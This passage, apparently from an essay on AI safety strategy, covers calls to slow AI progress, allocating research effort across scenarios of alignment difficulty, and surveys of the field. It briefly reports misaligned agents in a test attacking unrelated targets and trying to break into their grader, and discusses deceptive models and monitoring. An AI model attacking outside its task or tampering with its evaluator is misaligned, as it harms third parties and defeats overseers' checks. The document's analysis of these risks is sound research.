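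Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed within a week. In it, he gives two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build AI. Second, the Hugging Face attack showed him what misaligned agents could do together. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program grading them. He fears that an equally misaligned but more capable group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

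He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI. Amodei still considers a pause or complete stop neither feasible nor desirable. He believes developers can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

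| Call | Speed | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | AI may design its successors before institutions are ready | Alignment research needs time to keep up; no estimate of how hard the problem is |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Automated research may outrun understanding and control | No estimate |
| Pachocki, September | Progress could continue into recursive self-improvement | Present training and monitoring are too weak for further scaling at full speed |
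| Amodei, September | AI has advanced much faster since the summer | Current models can be dangerously misaligned, but one or two more years of work could greatly reduce the risk |
| Amodei, November | "Everything is happening faster" | Safe AI is possible if developers take enough care |

All five mention speed, but only Pachocki and Amodei say much about difficulty, and both differ from MIRI. Amodei wants a slowdown because he thinks alignment research will succeed if it has more time, while MIRI wants a halt because it does not expect research to succeed on anything like the present schedule. Amodei's view is close to the middle row of the invented table of delays.

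Some people doubt that AI progress is accelerating. Scientific American quoted Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, who thought the large AI companies were "jumping on" a wave of hype about self-improvement. METR's October assessment of Anthropic has since provided outside evidence of acceleration, though its margin of error is wide. A person who still expects ordinary progress has less reason to support a slowdown, since safety research may keep up without one.

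### Whether a slowdown is achievable

Companies that want to slow down may still be unable to. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes growing agreement among AI companies that they may have to slow down, although none can risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two companies would most like to race while the other slows, and would least like to slow while the other races. Racing is therefore the better choice whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that both slowed.

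Beliefs about alignment difficulty can affect whether a company would keep an agreement to slow down. If a company thinks a race would probably end in a catastrophe that kills its own staff too, it would rather slow down than win, as long as its rival also slows down. It needs only good evidence that the rival is doing so. A company that expects alignment to be easy doesn't have this reason to slow down and will be tempted to break the agreement. Amodei's embedded evaluators would help in both cases because they could report whether a company is keeping its promises, but the agreement would also need penalties in the second case.

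Governments were less willing than the companies to accept a slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected one, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. By November the United States and China had agreed on a hotline for AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the hotline, but it does not limit how fast either country develops AI.

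Governance, like research, takes time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. If AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, a treaty or a theory that takes five years to complete will come too late. Short timelines therefore favour measures that are quick to adopt, such as voluntary company standards, over an international agreement, even though the agreement would do the most. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's view that companies should set standards in parallel, because laws take time.

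Voluntary measures may not address the danger. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but thought research was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He thought companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. That could reduce misuse, but it would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during OpenAI's own testing.

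People also disagree about what a slowdown should cover. The introduction published with Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self-improvement* describes the use of AI to design better AI as the biggest question in the debate. Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, would limit the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities, so someone would have to define which work counts. An experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as alignment or as a product improvement. Companies could get around a narrow definition by relabeling their work, while a broad one would stop some of the research the slowdown is meant to help.

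### Whether a slowdown would make AI safer

If a slowdown binds only some developers, the others might take the lead. In *The Lab Built to Slow AI Down*, Dace reads Anthropic's June essay partly as a warning that if one company paused with no way to check on the rest, the least cautious could benefit.

To put invented numbers on this, suppose a careful leader would cause a catastrophe with a probability of 20%, and a pause would cut that to 15%. A less careful rival would cause one with a probability of 50%. If the pause lets the rival get there first with probability *x*, the overall risk is

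15% × (1 − *x*) + 50% × *x*

This is below 20% only if *x* is less than about 14%. But if the leader uses the pause to cut its own risk to 5%, the pause is worthwhile as long as *x* is less than a third. How much a company can reasonably give up therefore depends on how much safety research can achieve in the time, which again depends on how difficult alignment is.

The same reasoning leads Amodei to combine pacing with restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. He wants to widen the American lead so that American companies can give up some of it to work on safety. Chinese officials can fairly see this as a plan to slow China more than America, which makes the global agreement in his third step harder to reach.

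Some people also suspect that the leading companies want a pause because they are ahead. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a personal blog post, points out that Anthropic would keep earning billions in revenue while its competitors stood still. That is a reason to want outsiders to set and check the rules, but it does not show that a slowdown would fail. A company that wanted only to protect its position would also have little reason to invite inspectors into its own training runs.

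Even a slowdown that binds everyone achieves little if nobody uses the time. Amodei considers this the main reason a pause made no sense in 2023. Models then could not act as coherent agents or deceive people in serious ways, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He would use an extra year or two to improve alignment, interpretability, testing and how carefully companies operate.

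Amodei's argument depends on today's models having the problems that matter. Soares, who expects a sharp break, would object that two years of experiments on models from before the break could produce false confidence. Hubinger's position fits more easily with Amodei's, because researchers could spend those two years on model organisms with long-term goals.

Pachocki points out that much of the progress in alignment and monitoring came from general progress in AI. Feedback from human raters was central to making the first AI assistants, and people could monitor written reasoning only once reasoning models existed. If this pattern continues, a strict freeze on capabilities would also hold back some safety work. He therefore wants developers to slow down and also to direct automated research towards alignment and monitoring. He also thinks society needs capable, aligned AI to defend itself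 against dangerous AI. He calls this the strongest argument for continuing quickly, but doesn't think it excuses recklessness.

Companies could also keep buying chips and collecting ideas during a pause, then make several years' progress in a few months once it ends. A jump like that would undo the gradual progress that Shah and colleagues' plan relies on, so researchers would gain time but lose the chance to learn step by step. A steady limit on the growth of computing power for capabilities work would prevent such a jump better than a complete stop with an end date, provided someone can enforce the limit for long enough.

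## Spreading effort when difficulty and time are uncertain

Most researchers are not very confident about how hard alignment is or when AGI will arrive. They think alignment might turn out easy, moderately hard or nearly impossible, and their forecasts for AGI span many years. This uncertainty alone does not justify a portfolio, in which researchers divide effort among lines of work that suit different scenarios, much as an investor holds many different shares.

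Investors diversify to avoid a ruinous loss and accept a lower average return in exchange. A funder who wants to maximize the chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe has no reason to make that trade. If each extra researcher achieves as much as the last, she should put all her money into the line of work with the highest average value across scenarios.

Adding people to a line of work has diminishing returns, because the first to enter take the most promising projects, and later arrivals take weaker ones or repeat what others have done. New researchers also need supervision, and an experienced researcher can train only a few before quality drops. Eventually an extra person does more good in the second-best line than in the crowded best one.

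### The portfolio calculation

All the values and probabilities below are invented. Each value is how much good the field would do in a given world if it put all its effort into one line of work. Training work has a negative value in the world where alignment is nearly impossible, because training techniques there can hide misalignment without fixing it.

| | Easy | Intermediate | Near-impossible | Average |
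|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | |
| Training work | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1.9 |
| Interpretability | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Governance | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2.5 |

The average weights each value by the probability of its world. For training work, the average is 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.9.

With constant returns, the whole field should work on governance because it has the highest average, 2.5. This holds even though governance is the best choice only in the world where alignment is nearly impossible, which has a 20% probability.

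Now suppose that returns follow a square root, so that four times as many people achieve twice as much. If *t*, *i* and *g* are the shares of effort that go to training work, interpretability and governance, the total value is

1.9√*t* + 2.4√*i* + 2.5√*g*, where *t* + *i* + *g* = 1

The division is best when moving a little effort from one line to another no longer helps. Extra effort on a line with average value *v* and share *x* adds value at a rate of *v*/(2√*x*), so this rate must be the same for all three lines. Each share is therefore proportional to *v*². The values of *v*² are 3.61, 5.76 and 6.25, which gives about 23% to training work, 37% to interpretability and 40% to governance.

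This division has a total value of 3.95, compared with 2.5 if everyone works on governance and 3.93 if the field divides its effort into equal thirds. In this example, nearly all of the gain comes from spreading effort rather than from finding the exact best shares.

A more pessimistic funder might give the three worlds probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The averages become 0.9, 2.6 and 3.9, and the best shares become about 4%, 30% and 67%. She would nearly abandon training work, even though she agrees with the first funder about what each line of work achieves in each world. If she had to use the first funder's shares, she would lose about 6% of the value possible under her own.

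The shares depend at least as much on the invented values as on the probabilities. Returning to the first set of probabilities:

- If interpretability is worth 3 in the intermediate world instead of 4, its share falls from 37% to 27%.
- If training work does four times as much harm in the near-impossible world, its share falls from 23% to 12%.
- If governance is worth 3 in the near-impossible world instead of 6, perhaps because governments ignore the warning, its share falls from 40% to 28%.

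Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and reasonable people could differ about them by more than these amounts.

The square root is also an assumption. If returns diminish more slowly, so that value grows with effort to the power 0.8, the shares become 12%, 39% and 48%. A line of work may have increasing returns at first. Three people might achieve nothing in a project that needs thirty, and a funder with a small budget would then do better to pay for one full team than for parts of three. The formula is also wrong for a line whose average is below zero, because squaring makes the number positive and gives a share to work that should get nothing.

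Uncertainty about arrival dates enters the calculation in the same way as uncertainty about difficulty. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives early enough to reduce interpretability's value in the intermediate world from 4 to 1. Its average value there is then 2.5, and its best share of effort falls from 37% to about 22%. The difference goes to training work and governance, provided their values don't change if AGI arrives early. A fuller calculation would also assign a lower value to slow governance, such as treaties, if AGI arrives early, and would account for differences in leverage between dates.

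The example leaves out how lines of work depend on one another. Governance may give interpretability researchers the years they need, and their findings may be the evidence that persuades a government to act. If each line of work is worth little without the other, the field has another reason to support both.

### Anthropic's portfolio

In its 2023 strategy statement, Anthropic argued for a portfolio of research that covered three scenarios for how hard alignment might be, because it found even the near future of AI hard to predict and the safety of later systems harder still. It aimed to improve the outcome in intermediate scenarios, where it thought safety research was most likely to have an outsized effect, and to raise the alarm in pessimistic ones, where research would probably change little. It also wanted the research to be of some use if alignment proved easy.

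The plan had two main products, and Anthropic expected to use both in every scenario.

| | Better techniques for making AI safe | Better ways to tell how safe an AI is |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Help developers train beneficial systems | Show that those systems are safe |
| Intermediate | May be what prevents a catastrophe | Make sure that the remaining risk is low |
| Pessimistic | Their failure is a sign that the problem is insoluble | Convince others that it is insoluble |

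Anthropic was looking for work that keeps some value however hard alignment turns out to be, whereas each line of work in the calculation's portfolio mainly suits one scenario. Anthropic expected the balance of its work to shift as it learned more. New training methods might be its most important contribution if alignment proved tractable, but it would rely increasingly on research that finds where those methods fail if alignment proved harder.

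Readers questioned the statement on a public forum in 2023, and an Anthropic employee replied. The employee would not give official probabilities for the scenarios but said that views inside the company averaged out to a roughly even spread, because so little evidence favoured any one scenario. The employee called a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario "absolutely terrifying".

Even so, the employee said that Anthropic's research then focused more on the optimistic scenarios, partly because progress seemed easiest there. Work on scenarios where alignment is relatively easy might raise the chance of a good outcome from, say, 20% to 30%, and the employee knew of no way to gain as much for the same effort in the hard ones. Another reason was that later methods build on simple ones. In many pessimistic scenarios, the simple methods appear to work and then fail, so researchers need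 to build them before they can study the failure.

The reply presented mechanistic interpretability as a deliberate way to prepare for pessimistic scenarios. Anthropic considered it a high-risk bet that might not succeed in time to matter. If it did succeed, it could show whether the world was in a pessimistic scenario and provide evidence strong enough to persuade others. The strategy statement also named interpretability as the best hope for the harder intermediate scenarios.

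One reader objected that the lines of work in such a portfolio can work against each other. Anthropic says it needs to train frontier models to study them. This is fairly harmless if alignment is easy, but it may be very dangerous if alignment is nearly impossible and deception appears abruptly. In that case, building the models harms the whole portfolio, including the part meant for pessimistic worlds. The reader also complained that an even spread of probability leaves a company too much freedom, because it can defend almost any action by citing a scenario where it would be right.

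A portfolio can meet this complaint only if, for any action that helps in one scenario and harms in another, its owner states how likely each scenario is and how large the effects are, then accepts the net result. Anthropic's statement included no such calculation, and the employee's even spread was informal.

These statements describe Anthropic's thinking in 2023, and its leaders have since sounded more confident about the technical problem. In January 2026 Leike thought that alignment increasingly looked solvable, and in November Amodei wrote that developers can build AI safely if they take enough care. Neither gave new probabilities, but both views are hard to reconcile with a one-in-three chance that nobody can align a system more capable than people.

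### Pushing past the present margin

Olah proposed a rule that does not need a full table of values. As Martin reports it in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, people who are unsure how hard alignment is should promote any method beyond the "present margin of safety research". A method qualifies if nobody would otherwise work on it and it reduces risk in some scenarios.

The square-root example shows why neglect matters. Suppose the field currently puts 70% of its effort into training work, 20% into interpretability and 10% into governance (these figures are also invented). The next bit of effort adds *v*/(2√*x*), so it does about 2.4 times as much good in interpretability as in training work, and 3.5 times as much in governance. Training work is nearly as valuable as governance on average, but it is so crowded that one more person makes little difference.

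The rule also lets people with different beliefs agree on what to do next. People who expect alignment to be easy and people who expect it to be hard may both accept that a certain method would help at a certain level of difficulty and that nobody is developing it. Martin thought in 2023 that researchers were already working seriously on levels 4 to 6, so refining RLHF, at level 2, would not extend the range of difficulty being addressed.

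The weakness of Olah's rule is that it counts the risk a method reduces "in some scenarios" but not the risk it adds in others. Suppose a neglected method is worth 2 in the easy world, 0 in the intermediate one and −4 in the near-impossible one. With the first funder's probabilities, its average value is 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = −0.2. Olah's rule would recommend the method, even though working on it would make the world less safe on average.

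Neglect can be a warning in such cases, because other people may have considered the method and judged it too dangerous. Suppose ten groups independently consider a harmful method, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 89%. The most optimistic group decides for everyone, and it is more likely to go ahead if it follows a rule of looking for work nobody else is doing. In 2023, one of Anthropic's critics raised the same worry about companies that push the frontier forward for the sake of safety research.

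Martin asked readers whether Olah's rule was the right response to uncertainty. He thought that admitting the uncertainty weakens the case against work such as Constitutional AI, since the work does good in some worlds. He was right, but the uncertainty also weakens the case for such work, since it may not help in other worlds.

The rule also can't rank the methods that pass it. A small improvement in scalable oversight and a completely new kind of AI could both lie past the margin. Martin considered the hopes for the new kind of AI "pretty thin", and time spent on it is taken away from oversight. To repair the rule, people would have to promote neglected work in order of its average value, and only where that average is above zero, which would require the probabilities the rule was meant to avoid.

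### Finding out how hard alignment is

Some research is valuable mainly because it shows which scenario we are in. Martin points out that choosing an approach would be far simpler if anyone knew this, and Anthropic listed gathering such information among its top priorities.

We can quantify this with the invented example. If the field knew which world it was in before dividing its effort, it would choose as follows.

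| World | Training work | Interpretability | Governance | Value | Value with the original shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 0% | 20% | 2.24 | 1.59 |
| Intermediate | 31% | 55% | 14% | 5.39 | 5.14 |
| Near-impossible | 0% | 10% | 90% | 6.32 | 4.53 |

The average total across the three worlds rises from 3.95 to 4.63, or about 17%. The field could spend up to 27% of its effort on getting the answer and still end up with a higher total. The 27% figure is an upper limit because it assumes that the answer is certain and arrives before the rest of the effort is spent.

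More than half of the gain comes from the world where alignment is nearly impossible, although that world has only a 20% probability. To get that part of the gain, the field would have to move 90% of its effort into governance and stop training work altogether. If researchers accept the evidence but don't change their work, they gain nothing from it. If there is an even chance that they respond, the most effort they should devote to getting the evidence falls from 27% to 15% of their total.

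This world is also the hardest to recognise, because it may look like the easy one until someone builds a very powerful system. A test that could identify the intermediate world but not tell the easy world from the near-impossible one would provide only about half the gain.

The Anthropic employee described some ways to get better evidence. A model may try to deceive people before it is good at it, so researchers can look for clumsy attempts in small models or early in training. They can also look for signs that a deceptive answer is becoming more likely before the model gives one. Or they can deliberately weaken a model's supervision and see whether misalignment develops. By varying the strength of supervision and the model's capability, they could estimate when a stronger model would become misaligned under ordinary supervision.

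All of these assume that weaker systems show early forms of what stronger ones will do. Someone who expects Soares's sharp break would learn little from a reassuring result but might learn more from an alarming one, because misalignment that already resists correction in weak models is a bad sign on almost any view.

Failed research is also ambiguous evidence of difficulty, because techniques can fail when too few people work on them or when those people choose the wrong approach. This complicates Anthropic's plan to treat the failure of its techniques as an important sign that alignment is insoluble. A researcher could reduce the ambiguity by writing down beforehand what result she would expect if alignment were of intermediate difficulty and what she would expect if it were nearly impossible.

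The evidence then has to reach someone who can act on it. A safety researcher can change her own project, but if alignment is nearly impossible, the useful response is to stop building more powerful AI, which only companies and governments can do. One of Anthropic's critics objected that the company had said little about how it would sound the alarm and had made no binding commitment about what would follow. Governments may also want stronger proof than researchers do, especially if a rival country is still building. Research into how hard alignment is would be more useful if developers agreed in advance which findings would make them stop, and if outsiders could check those findings.

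### One person's choice

The shares in the calculation are for the whole field. One researcher out of a thousand adds too little effort to cause noticeable diminishing returns, so she should usually put all her effort into one line of research, even if she thinks the field should support three.

A researcher's skills matter as well as how neglected a field is. With the invented 70–20–10 split, an average person does 3.5 times as much good in governance as in training work, and 2.4 times as much in interpretability as in training work. Someone twice as good at interpretability as at governance would do more good in interpretability, at 4.7 times the training-work baseline compared with 3.5 times in governance. Specialising increases the difference, because a person who splits her week between two fields takes longer to become good at either.

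Shlegeris can therefore spend all his own time on control even though he mentioned about 20% when discussing what share of safety research should go to control.

Individual choices do not automatically add up to a good portfolio. If everyone gave the intermediate world a probability of 50% and chose the work that is best in the most likely world, everyone in the example would work on interpretability, and nobody would prepare for the other worlds, which together are just as likely. If everyone instead moved to the most neglected line of work at once, it would soon be overcrowded. Researchers need to know roughly where others are going, and large funders and companies, whose decisions are large enough to affect the returns to each line of work, need to consider how effort is divided across the whole field.

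Dickens took this marginal view when he reviewed 34 areas of interest in AI safety for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He wanted to find neglected projects and identify where the next dollar or full-time worker would reduce risk the most. The answer changes once enough people act on it.

### Plans that need everything to go right

A field can divide its effort among many projects and still depend on a single story about the future. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* criticises plans in which each step works only if some condition holds, so that one false condition ruins the whole plan. Its main example is the safety plan of Shah and colleagues, which it considers the best from any leading company. It finds at least eight conditions there:

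1. AI improves at a fairly predictable pace, with no large jumps.
2. Once stronger abilities appear, there is enough time to work out safeguards.
3. Someone can tell which level of capability is dangerous.
4. Tests can bring out dangerous abilities where they exist.
5. Developers can align the AI that helps with alignment, or can easily spot its misalignment, or don't need it to be aligned.
6. Google spends enough of its computing power on alignment instead of on something more profitable.
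7. An AI useful enough to solve alignment is not itself a threat to human survival.
8. An AI below superintelligence can solve alignment.

If a plan depends on eight independent conditions, each with a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all eight hold is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. If each has an 80% chance, it is about 17%. A reader could therefore find every step of the plan convincing and still be wrong to expect it to work.

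The post's remedy is a plan that can succeed in more than one way. Such a plan might include three actions, each able to work even if the conditions behind the other two turn out to be false. If each action had an independent 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 87.5%. The fifth condition on the list already works partly this way, because any one of its three routes is enough.

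Developing a fallback can be a better use of effort than strengthening the main plan. Making one of the eight conditions certain raises the chance of success from 43% to 48%. Adding a fallback that works in 30% of the cases where the main plan fails raises the chance from 43% to 60%, slightly more than making three conditions certain would.

But the fallback has to work when the main plan fails. The post credits Shah and colleagues with a second line of defence, which limits the harm if the model is misaligned. This defence still requires time to put safeguards in place and some way to judge what the model can do. If a fallback required the first four conditions too, it would add only about 7 percentage points instead of 17.

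An entire field can have the same problem. The 2023 *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* judged that the big AI companies seemed to be "betting the farm on scalable oversight". That bet relied on no huge jumps in capability and no irreversible errors in how models generalise. Having separate research teams at several companies gives little protection if a single surprise would make all their work fail.

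The 43% is also open to challenge. Some of the conditions probably hold or fail together. For instance, slow and predictable progress makes time for safeguards more likely. If all eight always held or failed together, the chance would be 90%. Some failures would also be partial. If Google gave alignment less computing power than it should, research would slow, but it might not stop, and the outcome might not be a disaster.

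The number of conditions is also not a good measure by itself. A plan with one condition that has a 10% chance of being met is worse than a plan with eight conditions that each have a 90% chance. The post says in a footnote that the joint probability is what matters, but it uses fewer conditions as a rough guide. This matters for its preferred example of breadth, a governance report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher that considers four possible futures and how each might end well. Barnett and Scher favour the one they call "Off Switch and Halt", which, according to the post, depends on the fewest conditions. A halt may need few things to go right, but one of them is agreement among rival governments, and in 2026 the American president rejected even a slowdown.

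The post recommends spreading effort mainly across whole strategies, because these cover the most probability and a plan with branches at every step soon becomes unmanageable. It also recommends that companies publish what they would do if a step in their main plan failed, and that governments require separate plans for different speeds of takeoff. A commenter suggested adding measures that take few resources and do not interfere with anything else, such as writing stories about well-behaved AI for future models to learn from. Each would probably have little effect, but a measure that takes almost no resources is worth trying even if it has only a small chance of helping.

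### How the field divides its effort now

No count covers everyone who works on AI safety, and the available counts differ in whom they include. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* catalogues technical research and leaves out policy. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists organisations, including those in governance, and estimates their staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn and published work. A classification of papers accepted at three large machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026 is newer and covers much more academic research.

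| Approach | Full-time workers, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* | Full-time workers, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | Conference papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alignment training | Over 500 | No separate figure | 457 |
| Interpretability | 100–200 on reverse-engineering networks alone | About 120 | 657 |
| Control | 5–50 | 11 | 9 |
| Agent foundations | No estimate | 8 | 27 |
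| Governance and other non-technical work | Left out | About 500 | 26 |

The growth analysis estimates that the whole technical field has about 600 full-time workers, while the review finds over 500 in ordinary alignment training alone. The counts can differ this much because the review includes the teams that adjust models after pre-training at most AI companies. The growth analysis is meant to cover only teams that work full-time on safety, and it counts 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

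Commenters thought the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were too low. One also noticed that updates keep raising the estimates for earlier years and suggested that the current total might be too low by 50–100%. The method also assigns each organisation to only one category, so it counts all 40 people at Anthropic as interpretability researchers.

The figure for governance may be too high because it includes 50 people at the European AI Office and staff at research centres with wider interests. One of these centres is listed with 25 people, but a member guessed that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of transformative AI.

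The conference figures come from a language model that classified papers by their titles and abstracts. It labeled 2,328 of 55,794 papers as AI safety, with the yearly share rising from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Control and governance are almost absent from these papers, partly because much safety work appears in reports and blog posts, and few policy researchers submit to machine-learning conferences.

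Despite these problems, the sources agree that control and agent foundations are small fields and that interpretability is a large one. The size of ordinary training depends on whether making a commercial model helpful and polite counts as alignment. If that work counts, ordinary training dominates technical safety research. Companies would pay for most of it anyway, so under Olah's rule other funders have little reason to add more.

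Research agendas are spread much more evenly across views of alignment difficulty than researchers are. Outside its section on tests of AI systems, the *Shallow review* labels 21 agendas average-case, 16 pessimistic and 14 worst-case, though its *Methodology* describes this classification as a best guess. Eight of the agendas in its theory section together have between 14 and 73 full-time workers, far fewer than ordinary training has alone.

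Governance makes up about 45% of the 1,100 people in the growth analysis, or about 31% if the review's 500 training staff are added to the total. The 40% in the invented example came from made-up values, so its closeness to these figures is not evidence that the division is right. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting surveyed 59 leaders and thinkers working on existential risk and AI safety. Advocacy and policy were among the areas that respondents most wanted to expand, while technical safety research came tenth out of fourteen. The respondents were a selected group, and some may have understood the questions about reallocating resources differently from others.

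The size of the field may matter more than how its people are divided among lines of work. In the invented example, moving from equal thirds to the ideal shares raises the total value by less than 1%, while doubling the number of people in every line raises it by 41%. The *Shallow review* estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at each of five large AI companies, and less than 1% at one of them. The growth analysis finds that the number of technical safety workers has grown by about 21% a year, enough to double it in just under four years. A commenter estimated that the number of people improving AI's capabilities was growing by 30–40% a year.

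## How far the two beliefs explain what researchers do

Headcounts don't show why researchers chose their work. If beliefs about difficulty and timelines drove the choice, researchers with different estimates would do different work. A single survey could check this, but a correlation would be weak evidence of cause. Interpretability researchers, for example, might share an estimate because it led them to interpretability, because they formed it on the job, or because their employer hires people who already hold it. A better test is whether researchers change their work when their estimates change, but this requires following the same people over time.

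### What the surveys measured

Four surveys come close to testing the first prediction. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the views of alignment researchers. It was written for AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research itself. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) covers AI experts more broadly. In 2026, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI to show compassion for all sentient beings, ran polls on disputed questions in alignment. The fourth is the February 2026 *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which polled 59 people before a summit on existential risk.

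| Survey | Respondents | How they were found | Link to respondents' own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berg and colleagues | About 125 alignment researchers | Almost all through a post on the web forum LessWrong | None reported |
| Field | 111 AI experts | Mostly by email, with about 10% replying | Broad occupation only |
| CaML | A panel of 14, plus 1,444 votes from forum users on 15 questions | Invitation for the panel, open voting for the rest | None reported |
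| *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* | 59 leaders and thinkers | Summit attendees who agreed to share their answers | None; it covers what the field should fund |

Most of AE Studio's respondents did not expect AGI within five years, and they generally doubted that current research was on track to solve alignment. People with both views have more reason than most to invest in slow theoretical work, yet respondents found theory the least promising kind of research and preferred evaluations and interpretability. They may doubt that theory can succeed, but Berg and colleagues suspect that the popular approaches appeal because they offer quick, measurable and prestigious progress. Berg and colleagues did not test this, and their company favours neglected approaches, which gives it a reason to consider the popular ones overrated.

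Field found two camps, one that sees AI as a tool that people can control and one that sees it as an agent that they may not be able to control. Safety researchers leaned towards the second. Their average agreement that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly was 1.29 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), compared with 2.93 for academics. Beliefs therefore vary with occupation, but the comparison treats safety researchers as one group and doesn't separate them by approach. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that they come from only seven people. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme.

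In CaML's poll, 84% of forum voters agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide from mechanistic interpretability tools, but CaML does not report how many of them work on such tools. The panel leaned towards agreeing that extra work on preventing vast suffering matters more than extra work on existential risk, while forum voters leaned towards disagreeing. CaML had chosen a panel that mostly focuses on suffering, so the result is weak evidence about alignment researchers in general.

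The wording of the polls in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) was also a problem. One reader replied that their answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on how CaML defined its terms.

### Timelines and priorities among safety leaders

The summit survey is the best evidence for the first prediction. Its organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of existing by 2033. Respondents who expected it by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards spending less.

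This fits the idea that beliefs about time affect priorities, but a respondent can want the field to fund something without working on it. The organisers also asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment rather than how hard alignment is, and that probability also depends on how competently people respond. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher probabilities, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in timelines account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. With 59 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.48 to zero.

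Respondents' estimates of risk ranged from 5% to 95%, yet 43 of the 59 wanted more effort to prevent people from using AI to seize power. A commenter pointed out that widely read memos at the summit had promoted this cause. An organiser replied that attendees had voted on which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them.

The survey could also understate the effect of timelines, because people who think AGI is very far away rarely become AI safety leaders, and the effect is hard to detect when nearly everyone surveyed has similar timelines. The middle half of the dates given at the summit fell between 2031 and 2036. A commenter compared this with a 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, in which the middle half of the dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120.

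Selection can create a link between two beliefs. Suppose there are 400 people, 100 for each combination of short or long timelines and easy or hard alignment. Everyone joins the safety field except the 100 who think that AGI is distant and alignment is easy. Within the field, everyone with long timelines thinks alignment is hard, compared with half of those with short timelines. The two beliefs look connected there, although they were unrelated in the original group.

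Imprecise questions have the opposite effect, making real correlations look weaker. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that experts give substantially different answers when a question's wording changes. If 60% of the variation in the answers to each of two questions reflected real differences between people and the rest was noise, a true correlation of 0.42 would show up as 0.25.

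Leaders' beliefs do not clearly predict what share of their staff AI companies assign to safety either. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists this share for five large companies, along with the probability of doom that their leaders have stated. The company whose leaders gave the highest probability, 25%, has less than 5% of its staff on safety teams. The company with the second highest, 20%, has less than 1%, although its leaders expect superintelligence by 2030. At a company whose leaders put the probability at about 2%, the share is less than 3%. Five companies are too few for a statistical test, and these shares are only upper limits, but the second company shows that leaders who say the danger is high and close may still assign a very small share of staff to reducing it.

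### People who changed their minds

Some well-known cases fit the second prediction. MIRI moved from theory to governance after it lost confidence that research would finish in time, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he no longer saw much need for speculative alignment research. Google DeepMind's interpretability team is a less clear case because disappointing results influenced its change of direction at least as much as AGI timelines did.

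We know about these cases because people announced them. A researcher who halves her timeline but continues with the same project has no change of project to announce. If 100 researchers changed their estimates, and ten changed projects and wrote about it, readers would see the ten cases that support the prediction but not the 90 that count against it.

Researchers can also change an estimate without having a reason to change their work. *What should AI safety be trying to achieve?*, a summary of interviews from *Big Picture AI Safety*, reports that in 2024 Hubinger considered interpretability the only way to rule out deception completely. He still recommended it in November 2025, after lowering his estimate of the threat from pre-training. His case for interpretability rested on other threats, so the lower estimate gave him no reason to change his recommendation, and his example is not evidence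 either way on whether his beliefs drive his choice.

### Leike and Hubinger

The first prediction seems to fail for Leike and Hubinger. They disagree about how hard the rest of alignment will be, but both want AI to take over much of alignment research and expect to learn a lot from experiments on current models.

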